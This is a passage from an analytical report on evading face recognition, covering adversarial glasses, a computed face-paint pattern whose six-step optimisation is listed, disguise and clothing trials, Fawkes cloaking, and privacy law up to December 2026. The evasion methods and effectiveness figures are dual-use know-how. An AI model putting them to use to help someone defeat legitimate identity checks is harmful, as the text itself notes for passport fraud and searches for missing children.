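The best-known early example is a pair of glasses from *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif and colleagues, 2016). According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the researchers computed a perturbation on digital photos, confined to an area shaped like a glasses frame, then printed it and put it on real frames. The glasses could help the wearer dodge recognition or impersonate someone else. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* that tests of such objects usually keep the person and the camera in fixed positions under perfect lighting.

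In the team's own trial, fourteen volunteers walked past three cameras, first without a disguise and then with several that the team had designed. When the camera faced them directly, as at a passport gate, both of the networks tested recognised everyone without a disguise and more than 70% of people in seven of the ten disguise conditions. In a hall with the camera high in a corner, one of the networks, FaceNet-512, recognised more than 70% of people in only one disguise condition, and in a corridor with harsh spotlights it did so in only two. Poor camera conditions therefore help people avoid recognition, whether or not they wear a computed pattern.

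A video camera also gets many attempts. If a disguise worked in 90% of frames and the system checked 20 frames, the chance of it working in all of them would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. (Frames of one person resemble one another, so the real chance would be higher.)

### Adversarial Camouflage

Glasses need accurate printing, and later designs needed a 3D printer or a projector. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, looked for something that people could paint on their faces by hand. Their program searches only stripes and chevrons, which it describes by colour, width and angle. It therefore adjusts a handful of numbers instead of tens of thousands of pixel values:

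1. Draw a random pattern.
2. Detect and align the faces in a set of photos, and use a face parser (a program that labels the parts of a face) to select the regions to paint. The paper doesn't list these regions.
3. Blend the pattern into those regions at 40% opacity.
4. Compute the embeddings and their average cosine similarity to reference embeddings.
5. Change the colours, width and angle in the direction that lowers this similarity. Keep each stripe at least a sixteenth of the image wide, so that a person can paint it.
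6. Stop after 500 rounds, or after 100 without improvement, and keep the pattern that gave the lowest recognition accuracy.

The program searches for patterns using the gradient of similarity but chooses the final pattern by how many recognition errors it causes, because similarity can fall without crossing the match threshold. A second version of the search allows only colours close to those on a fixed list, for settings such as the military where bright paint would stand out.

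The pattern is the same for every face, so users need neither photos of themselves nor a computer. An operator can also copy it easily. Nobody seems to have tested a network retrained on painted faces, but the retraining that defeated Fawkes and LowKey needed only examples of the perturbation, and anyone can make examples of this pattern by painting faces or simulating the paint.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues ran the search ten times on each of four networks and tested the resulting patterns on ten networks. Seven were convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The other three were based on transformers, which compare distant parts of the image directly. The team then used ChatGPT's image generator to paint the most promising patterns onto 92 photos of 32 people. In this simulation, the best pattern, a chevron design, cut average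 accuracy to 26%, while two random patterns left it at 86% and 88%.

The researchers then tested the patterns on real faces. They painted 20 volunteers with three patterns in turn, each taking five to ten minutes, and photographed them in five poses at two distances. Volunteers who normally wear glasses posed with and without them, bringing the total to 1,120 photos. The table shows how often selected networks matched photos of the same person.

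| Network | No paint | Random pattern | Best pattern | Best pattern in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% | 16.2% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% | 3.5% |
| IResNet-50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% | 31.0% |
| IResNet-100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% | 11.7% |
| TransFace (transformer) | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% | 49.7% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% | 26.2% |

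Random paint lowered the networks' accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the pattern found by the search lowered it by another 14.7. But even with the best pattern, four out of five comparisons were still correct, and the larger networks and the transformers still recognised people more than 90% of the time. A current commercial system will probably behave more like the larger networks and transformers than like the two FaceNets.

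Borsukiewicz and colleagues say that their simulation exaggerates the effect but generally ranks patterns and networks correctly. The ranking was correct for the three patterns they painted but less reliable for networks. IResNet-100 was among the easiest networks to mislead in the simulation but among the hardest in the trial.

Recognition was easier in the trial than it would be on a street, because the light was good and even and each person's photos were all taken on the same day. The paint often moved similarity scores towards the threshold without crossing it, so a stricter threshold would have produced more misses. Several participants said Face ID wouldn't unlock their phones while they were painted, which the researchers attribute to a strict threshold. They expect the paint to work better in searches of very large galleries for the same reason. But a ranked search has no threshold,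 and the trial didn't test ranked searches.

The paper also doesn't say whether the networks compared painted faces with clean ones or with other painted ones. An operator would normally have a clean gallery photo. A network might rate two faces with the same chevrons as more alike than a painted face and a clean one, so the trial could understate the protection if it compared painted faces with each other.

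### Disguises that nobody computed

Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that covering the face usually gives simpler and stronger anonymity. A study by Petrelli and colleagues supports this. They asked six product designers how they would avoid face recognition, without explaining how it works, and got 120 ideas. The team mocked up 50 of them and tested them on themselves. All the disguises that worked hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose. Most makeup failed, as did masks that left those areas visible.

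The researchers then tested seven disguises in a larger trial, in which 39 people walked towards a camera. Three had lights that the wearer could switch on and off. The researchers ran every video through 54 combinations of detector, network and distance measure, and reported the most accurate combination for each disguise. Even then, dusty safety goggles cut recognition to between 40% and 44% in each of the three ethnic groups they compared. A snood (a tube of thin fabric pulled over the face) with a pattern of lines cut it to between 18% and 33%.

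An operator has to pick one combination in advance, so real accuracy would probably be lower. These open-source systems were also weaker than the leading ones and made some mistakes even on bare faces. The study is still a useful check on computed patterns because it shows how much an ordinary object can affect recognition. But all the snoods were patterned, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the pattern and how much from the fabric over the face.

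### Clothing sold as protection

A recogniser crops the face before it computes an embedding. A T-shirt is almost entirely outside that crop, so its pattern can hardly change the embedding. The pattern can only interfere earlier, with the software that finds faces or people in the picture. If that software misses the wearer in every frame, the system has nothing to match. But a pattern that hides a body from a person detector may not hide the face from a face detector.

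HyperFace, one of the older designs, is by the Berlin artist Adam Harvey and covers fabric with shapes that software can mistake for eyes and mouths. According to Statewatch's *Anti-surveillance clothing aims to hide wearers from facial recognition*, it is meant to flood the system with false faces. The pattern doesn't change the embedding of the wearer's own face, and a system that processes every face it finds will still process that one.

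The Italian brand Cap_able sells knitwear and, since 2025, a cheaper T-shirt. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* reports that the shirt reaches "75 percent orange confidence" from YOLO, a program that finds and labels objects. This apparently means that YOLO is up to 75% confident that it sees an orange. The score doesn't show whether the shirt prevents face recognition. The Russian company NtechLab said its own software had found every face in Cap_able's promotional video, according to Biometric Update's 2023 article *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*. NtechLab sells face recognition and so has an interest in saying this, but Cap_able's founder also said, in The New York Sun's *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology*, that the garments can't stay effective forever.

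The most prominent launch of 2026 is noRecognition, by the American security specialist Bill Swearingen. According to Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026), he tests generated patterns against several models to see which disrupt person detection or face recognition, and says that wearers will still appear on video. Fast Company Middle East reports that he uses 11 models, but a buyer can't tell from that total how many of them recognise faces. The show notes for Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, an interview with Swearingen, describe person detection and face recognition as different problems.

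In the project's first public test, in August 2026, Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media covered a Toyota, not a face, in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock surveillance camera. According to TechSpot, he told reporters that it worked. The strongest patterns stay off the internet so that camera operators can't train on them, which also keeps outsiders from testing them. The range includes a neck gaiter, which could change the embedding by covering part of the face. A fair test would compare it with a plain gaiter. In the designers' trials, coverings that left the eyes free failed.

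Adversarial Apparel's *Anti-Surveillance T-Shirts* advertises shirts as disrupting face recognition, body mapping and object detection together. The German label Urban Privacy uses large prints intended to confuse recognition software. *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (Yaacov, 2026) cites experts who caution that the effect of such clothing depends on the system and the conditions.

For the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, an independent reviewer walked past a consumer security camera that sends an alert when it detects a person. Clothes from Yelo Pomelo and AntiAI Clothing set off no alert. When the reviewer wore Reflectacles, glasses that block infrared light, the camera still reported a person, but the reviewer's iPhone no longer recognised its owner. Face ID relies on infrared light, so the glasses may do much less against an ordinary camera. The test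 involved only one person and one camera, but it shows why buyers need to know whether a product disrupts detection or recognition.

In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security expert Schneier (2026) worries that people will rely on such clothes. He writes, "Without serious testing, there is no reason to trust the technology," and adds that a software update could make even a product that had passed a test ineffective. None of these products comes with published face recognition results comparable to the 20-person trial of face paint.

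### What viewers notice

Clothing and face paint are visible, but people who perturb photos usually want the changes to go unnoticed. Most papers argue that a change is invisible because it stays under a numerical limit. Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021) tested this with viewers in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*. They perturbed each face photo until it no longer matched another photo of the same person, with four methods that repeatedly query a network instead of using its gradients.

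For each method, 110 paid online workers saw one clean face and one heavily perturbed face as examples. Each worker then judged whether each of ten other photos had been altered, or said they couldn't tell. Eleven workers judged each photo, and the majority answer counted. The limit in this study, again called ε, applies to the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes), not to the change in each pixel.

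| Method | Limit ε | Average size of change | Photos that no longer matched | Viewers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 18 | 6.3 | 99.8% | 56% |
| NES | 18 | 5.7 | 98.6% | 61% |
| Square | 18 | 13.2 | 99.0% | 99% |
| Square | 14 | 10.0 | 93.0% | 60% |
| NES | 50 | 9.1 | 100% | 82% |

At a limit of 18, Bandits and Square had nearly the same success, but viewers were close to guessing for Bandits and almost always right for Square. This is partly because Square uses much more of the allowed change on every photo, while the others stop as soon as the photo fails to match. Size isn't the only factor, because in the last two rows viewers noticed the larger change less often than the smaller one. The comparison is somewhat noisy, since each figure rests on only 100 photos and accuracy for Square was higher at a limit of 12 than at 14.

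Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues found the same problem with DSSIM, the measure that Fawkes uses. It rose almost in step with the size of the change and predicted viewers' answers no better. No method defeated the network every time without viewers noticing the change.

A limit on pixel change is a poor measure of visibility because it ignores where the change is and what surrounds it. If dark hair with a pixel value of 40 meets a wall with a value of 200, shifting the photo sideways by one pixel changes the values along that edge by 160, and nobody notices. A faint grid of plus and minus 8 on a smooth forehead stays within a cap of 8, yet viewers may see it immediately. In the study, changes seemed easier to spot in bright photos that showed a lot of skin. Measures such as LowKey's LPIPS penalty are designed to account for this, but they only predict what viewers will notice.

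The workers knew that some photos had been altered and had seen what to look for. A stranger scrolling past would probably notice less than they did, though the user's friends might notice more because they know the face.

### Which photos people would post

People can notice a change to a photo without minding it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues asked 423 people about photos from Face-Off. In the first study, 167 people rated versions of a portrait and 163 rated versions of a photo with a small face and a dominant background. The amplification factor ranged from 1.4 to 2.4.

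Forty percent of respondents were willing to post at least one of the 20 perturbed versions of the portrait they saw. Most respondents accepted the background photo at all but the highest amplification, and one asked whether the researchers were showing the same picture repeatedly. Respondents who expressed strong privacy concerns tolerated more change in the portrait than others did.

All 20 versions were perturbed, so it's unclear whether people who declined to post the portrait disliked the perturbation or wouldn't have posted it anyway. The photos also showed someone other than the participant. In the second study, each participant therefore uploaded a photo they chose, and the service returned it with the perturbation amplified by a random amount. Answers from 93 people counted. Nearly all the privacy-conscious participants agreed to post the result, whatever the amplification. The others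 became less willing as the amplification rose, though most stayed neutral or agreed.

These answers are encouraging for anyone who designs such tools, but participants only stated their intentions and did not have to post anything. The researchers deleted the photos without looking at them and suspect that many showed more than a face. The amplifications that participants accepted also gave little protection on commercial services.

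### Differences between groups

A tool can protect some people better than others, and can also disfigure some people's photos more than others'. Merino and King tested Fawkes for both in *Who Wore It Best?* (2024). They cloaked about 127,000 American police photos of some 26,000 people at three strengths and compared them with the originals, using an ArcFace network and an unnamed commercial product.

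They measured protection mainly with d-prime, which is the difference between the average clean score and the average cloaked score in face matching, divided by the scores' typical spread. Three algorithms estimated the visible change. The table shows the results for the strongest cloak. Higher numbers mean more protection in the first two columns and more visible change in the other three.

| Group | Protection, ArcFace | Protection, commercial | Change, VIF | Change, PieAPP | Change, DISTS |
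|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American men | 3.13 | 0.83 | 0.237 | 0.336 | 0.055 |
| African American women | 2.82 | 0.67 | 0.205 | 0.297 | 0.039 |
| White men | 2.78 | 0.59 | 0.227 | 0.344 | 0.042 |
| White women | 2.10 | 0.60 | 0.182 | 0.331 | 0.030 |

African American men's scores fell most at every cloak strength on both recognisers. A second measure, roughly the average drop in score, showed the same pattern, except that white women's scores fell slightly more with the weakest cloak on the commercial product. By that measure, ArcFace similarity fell by 0.31 for African American men and 0.23 for white men at full strength.

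When Merino and King conclude that African Americans "paid less", they are referring to the ratio of visible change to protection. African American men had the most visible change on two of the three measures, but they also got more protection, so their ratio was favorable. The result also depends on how protection is measured. By average drop in score, white women often did best on ArcFace. Fawkes had applied the same DSSIM settings to everyone, so an equal budget evidently doesn't produce an equal change in appearance. Because algorithms judged the images, the study doesn't establish which group would find its photos less acceptable.

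It also does not report how many people a search would have missed. A score that falls by 0.31 may still be above the threshold, and a group with higher clean scores needs a larger drop to fall below it. The commercial product resisted the cloaks much better than ArcFace did for all four groups.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues had the opposite impression of their own tool. For some people from minorities, even strongly amplified perturbations failed to transfer to the commercial services. They stress that this isn't conclusive, and it came from a small set of faces and a different method. Merino and King's study covers far more people and is better evidence, but only about Fawkes on frontal police photos with uniform lighting. Whether a group gains or loses may well depend on the tool.

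The trials with volunteers can't settle whether disguises protect people of different races equally. In the disguise study, Petrelli and colleagues compared 22 white participants with nine from India and eight from Nigeria. When the wearers switched on a hat that floods the face with light, the best recognition rate fell from 82% to 55% for white participants (18 people to 12) and from 88% to 75% for Nigerian participants (seven people to six). Petrelli and colleagues suggest that the hat hides white faces but makes Black faces easier to recognise, yet recognition fell in both groups, and the change among Nigerian participants was a single person. Seven out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to almost 100%.

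The groups also differed in age. The white participants were between 23 and 76, while those from India and Nigeria were all students aged 35 or younger. A trial would need about 200 people in each group to distinguish reliably between recognition rates of 80% and 90%.

Small trials are better at comparing disguises than at comparing groups. In both the paint study and the disguise study, each person served as their own control, so differences between faces largely cancel out. Twenty volunteers are enough to show that the computed chevrons beat one random pattern and that the simulation greatly overestimated the paint's effect, but too few to estimate how often the paint would work for other people. Taking more photos of each volunteer doesn't solve this, because photos of the same face with the same paint tend to succeed or fail together. An average miss rate of 20% could mean that all twenty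 participants escaped recognition in a fifth of their photos, or that four escaped in every photo and the rest in none.

Disguises can also lead systems to name other people by mistake. When the systems in the disguise study failed to recognise a white participant, they most often named one bearded man from India. They did so 55 times when the white participants wore no disguise and about 950 times across the ten disguise conditions, or about 95 times per condition. The gallery held only 39 people, so the systems had few other names to choose from, but a larger gallery could also include someone for whom others are often mistaken.

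## Cloaking in real use: adoption, risks and the law

The main record of how many people use cloaks is the download count for Fawkes. The tool had nearly 100,000 downloads by 3 August 2020, according to the University of Chicago's *UChicago CS Researchers Create New Protection Against Facial Recognition*. It passed 500,000 by April 2021 and 840,000 by early May 2022, and the developers have not updated the figure since, according to BGR. Growth slowed from nearly 50,000 downloads a month between August 2020 and April 2021 to a little over half that between April 2021 and May 2022.

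These numbers measure interest. They include people who tried the program once and people who installed several versions, and they don't show whether a search later failed to find anyone. Fawkes has no phone version, so users have to move each photo to a computer and cloak it before posting. The developers hoped that social networks would offer cloaking as an option, but BGR reported in 2026 that people still run the program by hand.

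Cloaked photos are rare even under generous assumptions. If each of the 840,000 downloads had led to 100 cloaked photos online, there would be 84 million, or about 0.12% of the 70 billion images that Clearview AI now advertises.

### The services people want to avoid

Clearview AI, an American company, scrapes photos from the web and sells searches of them to police and other government agencies. It held 20 billion images in March 2022, when 3,100 US law enforcement clients had bought the software, according to IAPP's *Clearview AI now features 20 billion facial images* (2022). By June 2024 it held 50 billion, and police had run 2 million searches, twice as many as a year earlier, its chief executive told Biometric Update (*Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*). Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*, now lists more than 70 billion. These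 are all the company's own figures, and they count images, so one person may appear hundreds of times and another not at all.

US Customs and Border Protection bought access to Clearview AI in February 2026. FedScoop reports that the one-year deal includes 15 licences for the agency's intelligence division. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology* puts the deal's value at $225,000, or $15,000 per licence to search more than 60 billion images. Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* reports that Clearview is testing a tool that looks for a person's possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates, so a match may soon reveal more than a name and a link.

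PimEyes is open to the public, so it matters more to someone who fears a stalker than to someone who fears the police. There seems to be no reliable current figure for the size of its index.

Some of the largest galleries contain no scraped photos. US immigration agents use an app called Mobile Fortify, which draws on government databases of more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Agents have used these images while detaining suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters. The University of Chicago acknowledged when it announced Fawkes that cloaks have no effect on systems built from photos the operator obtained legitimately.

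### What cloaking new photos could change

For someone with no photos online, a cloak can work as designed, because the gallery contains no clean photo of her. Evtimov and colleagues include in this group people who have posted only in private. If such a person starts to post and cloaks every photo, a search of scraped photos can find only cloaked ones. Friends and employers would have to cloak their photos of her too, and the protection ends once an operator finds a network that resists her cloak. Posting cloaked photos is better than posting clean ones, but it can't be better than posting nothing, because a search can't return someone who isn't in the gallery. A cloak is therefore most useful to people who have to appear online anyway, for example on an employer's website.

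Cloaking new uploads gives very little protection to someone who already has many uncloaked photos online. Shawn Shan, one of the developers of Fawkes, advised such users to post even more photos, all cloaked, and said the tool keeps working when cloaked photos outnumber clean ones. His team's tests suggest that a simple majority is far from enough, because protection was poor when more than 15% of a user's photos were clean. A person with 50 clean photos would need about 280 cloaked ones to bring the clean share down to 15%.

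Even that would do little against a search for the nearest photo, since one clean photo can be enough for a match. Evtimov and colleagues tested users who moved the embeddings of their future photos in an arbitrary direction while some clean photos stayed in the gallery, and found that this did not increase their privacy.

Such a person still has two reasons to cloak. Old photos become less useful as a face ages, and cloaking new ones avoids giving the operator replacements, although this could take decades to help and the cloaks would have to keep working that long. A cloak can also protect a photo on an anonymous profile if someone uses that photo as the probe. Deleting or untagging old photos helps only if no scraper has copied them. Evtimov and colleagues still recommend doing so, since every clean photo kept out of the gallery makes the remaining ones easier to crowd out.

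A person photographed in public by strangers has no control over the probe. Evtimov and colleagues describe a stalker who identifies somebody in a public webcam stream and a criminal group that identifies people in news photos to retaliate against them. If the searcher uses scraped photos, the result depends on which photos of the person are online. If the searcher is an agent with Mobile Fortify, cloaked uploads make no difference, because the gallery comes from government records. Only covering the face could help at that moment. The stranger may also post the photo online, where a scraper can collect it uncloaked.

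### Risks to users and to other people

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry most about false confidence. Some people would never have put their photos online, but might do so because they believe a cloak protects them, and would then have less privacy than before. Users have no way to notice the mistake, since they can't see the operator's results. The early publicity made this more likely. The university announced that Fawkes was nearly 100% effective against leading commercial systems, and BGR still quoted the developers' 100% figure in 2026, five years after other researchers found that Amazon and Microsoft recognised most cloaked users. (BGR did add that it is unclear whether companies have since learned to get around the cloaks.)

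A cloak can also draw attention to its user, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that law enforcement might target people whose cloaks it detects. This risk is greater when few people use cloaks. If one person in 10,000 uses one, detecting a cloak narrows a search a great deal, but it would reveal nothing if a social network cloaked everyone's photos.

A cloak that works can harm other people. If it hides every photo of Alice, a search for her behaves like a search for someone who isn't in the gallery. A match threshold can limit how often such a search returns a stranger, for example to about one time in a thousand. But an investigator who reviews the 50 closest candidates without a threshold would see only strangers, and the first may look a lot like Alice. Such a list can lead to wrongful arrests like those the Federation of American Scientists has counted, though none of those cases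 is known to involve a cloak.

Targeted cloaks carry a further risk for the user. If police search for the real person whom Fawkes used as a target, the search may return Alice's name because her cloaked photos are the closest match. This risk follows from how the tool works, though no test seems to have measured how often it would happen. People who supply decoys run a similar risk, which Evtimov and colleagues propose limiting through central coordination.

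A wrong match can also remain on record after the search. ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* describes a case in which some of the results for one person showed a different man and his family, and Homeland Security databases then linked those images to the person. The account is brief and doesn't mention any cloak, but an agency that stores a false match could repeat the error in later searches.

Cloaking can also defeat identity checks that most people would consider legitimate. A passport agency may search its records for each new applicant's face to stop one person from getting passports under two names. Someone who wants a second identity needs a photo that does not match the first one, which is what untargeted perturbations are designed to produce. This works only if applicants can supply their own digital photos, so an agency can prevent it by taking the photo itself. Police also use face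 search to identify victims, including missing children, and cloaking can defeat those searches too.

### Raising costs, acting together or changing the law

Ben Zhao, a University of Chicago professor who worked on Fawkes, argues that cloaks make it harder and more expensive for companies to recognise people without their consent. The strongest version of this argument doesn't require cloaks to be unbreakable. Mass face search is possible because each search costs so little. Every extra step, such as detecting cloaks or checking doubtful matches, makes it less attractive, and small operators may not bother. If social networks built cloaking in, users wouldn't have to remember to cloak their photos, and photos posted by friends would be cloaked too. Another member of the team, quoted by the University of Chicago, says that companies will exploit loopholes in any regulation, and that cloaks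 fill the gap between what the law accepts and what people want.

Clearview's chief executive at the time, Hoan Ton-That, replied in 2020 that his company already had billions of photos and could use Fawkes to improve its own network. Zhao answered that training on cloaked photos would corrupt the network, because Clearview wouldn't know which of a person's photos were cloaked. The retraining experiment by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues later showed that this reply fails, because an operator that cloaks clean photos itself knows which ones are cloaked.

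Another difficulty with the cost argument is that when few people use cloaks, operators have little reason to adapt, but the cloaks make their users stand out. Building cloaking in for everyone would solve that problem but give every operator a strong reason to retrain. Large operators can easily afford to retrain, so the argument applies best to small ones.

Evtimov and colleagues argue that protection has to come from other people's decoys, because an individual can't remove the clean photos that operators already hold. In their scheme, helping others and protecting oneself go together, because volunteers also keep their own new photos away from their true embeddings. They add a policy proposal. Decoys work with far smaller changes and in far smaller numbers when the volunteers know the operator's network, so a law that forced search companies to disclose their networks could give people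 more control. (It would also help anyone who wants to evade an identity check on the same network.)

They acknowledged that operators might filter out decoys, and that someone would need to test whether the scheme protects different groups equally well. They thought operators were unlikely to use more resistant networks, because resistance usually reduces accuracy. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues later avoided most of that loss by running two networks together. The main practical obstacle is coordination. Fawkes could attract 840,000 downloads because each user acts alone, but decoys need a lasting organisation to maintain the right number for each member.

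Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that only legislation can work. The best argument for this is that a law can cover photos that users can't alter. A regulator can order a company to delete copies it made ten years ago, or forbid searches regardless of which network the company uses. A law can also protect people who have never heard of cloaks and people whom strangers photograph. But this protection depends on whether the law applies to the company and whether anyone enforces it, and it may not stop a stalker who runs a publicly available network at home.

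### The law in December 2026

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has prohibited selling or using AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases through the untargeted scraping of facial images" from the internet or surveillance footage. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

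In the Act, "untargeted" describes collecting faces without looking for particular people, whereas in research on perturbations it describes changing an embedding without moving it toward a chosen target. The ban does not cover people who perturb their own photos, with or without a target.

The Act's ban covers systems that create or expand a database, so it does not clearly forbid searching one that already exists. The Act also applies to foreign companies mainly when they offer a system in the EU or when its output is used there. If an American officer searches an American database that contains a Belgian's photo, data protection law is probably a better basis for challenging the search.

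Regulators have used that route against Clearview for years. Italy's data protection authority fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Greek, French and Dutch authorities later fined it too. It is harder to collect the fines and stop the scraping. In *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová calls the Clearview case a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and writes that the test is not going well.

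The British case shows how long this can take. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice for scraping images of UK residents. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because it thought that the company's work was outside the scope of UK law. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It held that Clearview's processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, which brings a foreign company under the UK version of the GDPR, and that serving foreign police does not exempt it. Privacy International's *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR* welcomes the broad definition of monitoring, which includes automated processing. (The organisation intervened in the case on the ICO's side.)

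Clearview then appealed again. The Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*), and there seems to be no judgment yet. The company argues that its technology doesn't monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If it is right about the effect of such an order, deletion orders threaten the company far more than any cloak does. But after more than four years, the courts are still deciding whether the regulator had the power to act. Even if Clearview loses, the case goes back to the first tribunal, which has yet to rule on the substance.

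In December 2026, the Alberta Court of Appeal held that Clearview had breached privacy law, after similar decisions in Quebec and British Columbia earlier that year (Mach, 2026, *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*).

In the United States, the most important statute is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008. It regulates how companies collect, keep, disclose and sell biometric identifiers, including face scans, and lets individuals sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per intentional or reckless one. Illinois amended it in 2024 so that each person can recover only once, instead of once per scan. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this limit to pending cases (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026). The most a company could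 owe a person whose face it recklessly scanned 200 times fell from $1 million to $5,000.

In a 2022 settlement of a BIPA lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private businesses in the United States. Government agencies, now its main customers, could mostly continue to use it.

A larger class action has not produced a lasting result. Clearview offered the people in its database and their lawyers a payout equivalent to 23% of the company's value if it went public or was sold, according to Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*. Those people would therefore have gained more if Clearview's business grew. Two class members objected, and the Seventh Circuit threw out the deal in July 2026. Maatman, Ryan and Zmick (2026), in *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy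 Class Settlement*, explain that the nationwide class and the state groups needed separate representatives because their interests differed. The court had no substantive objection to paying people through a stake in the company or to leaving out an order to change its conduct, according to ISBA's *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026). A new settlement could therefore also leave every photo in the gallery.

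Another Illinois case concerns embeddings. Apple's Photos app computes a faceprint of 128 numbers for each face it finds so that it can group photos by person. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 a judge refused to end a lawsuit over these faceprints, though the judge removed one of the three classes of plaintiffs. The judge held that data in Apple's cloud can count as in the company's possession even when it is encrypted. Nobody seems to have asked a court whether BIPA covers an embedding that a cloak has made inaccurate. It probably does, because the statute regulates scanning a face and doesn't require the scan to identify the right person.
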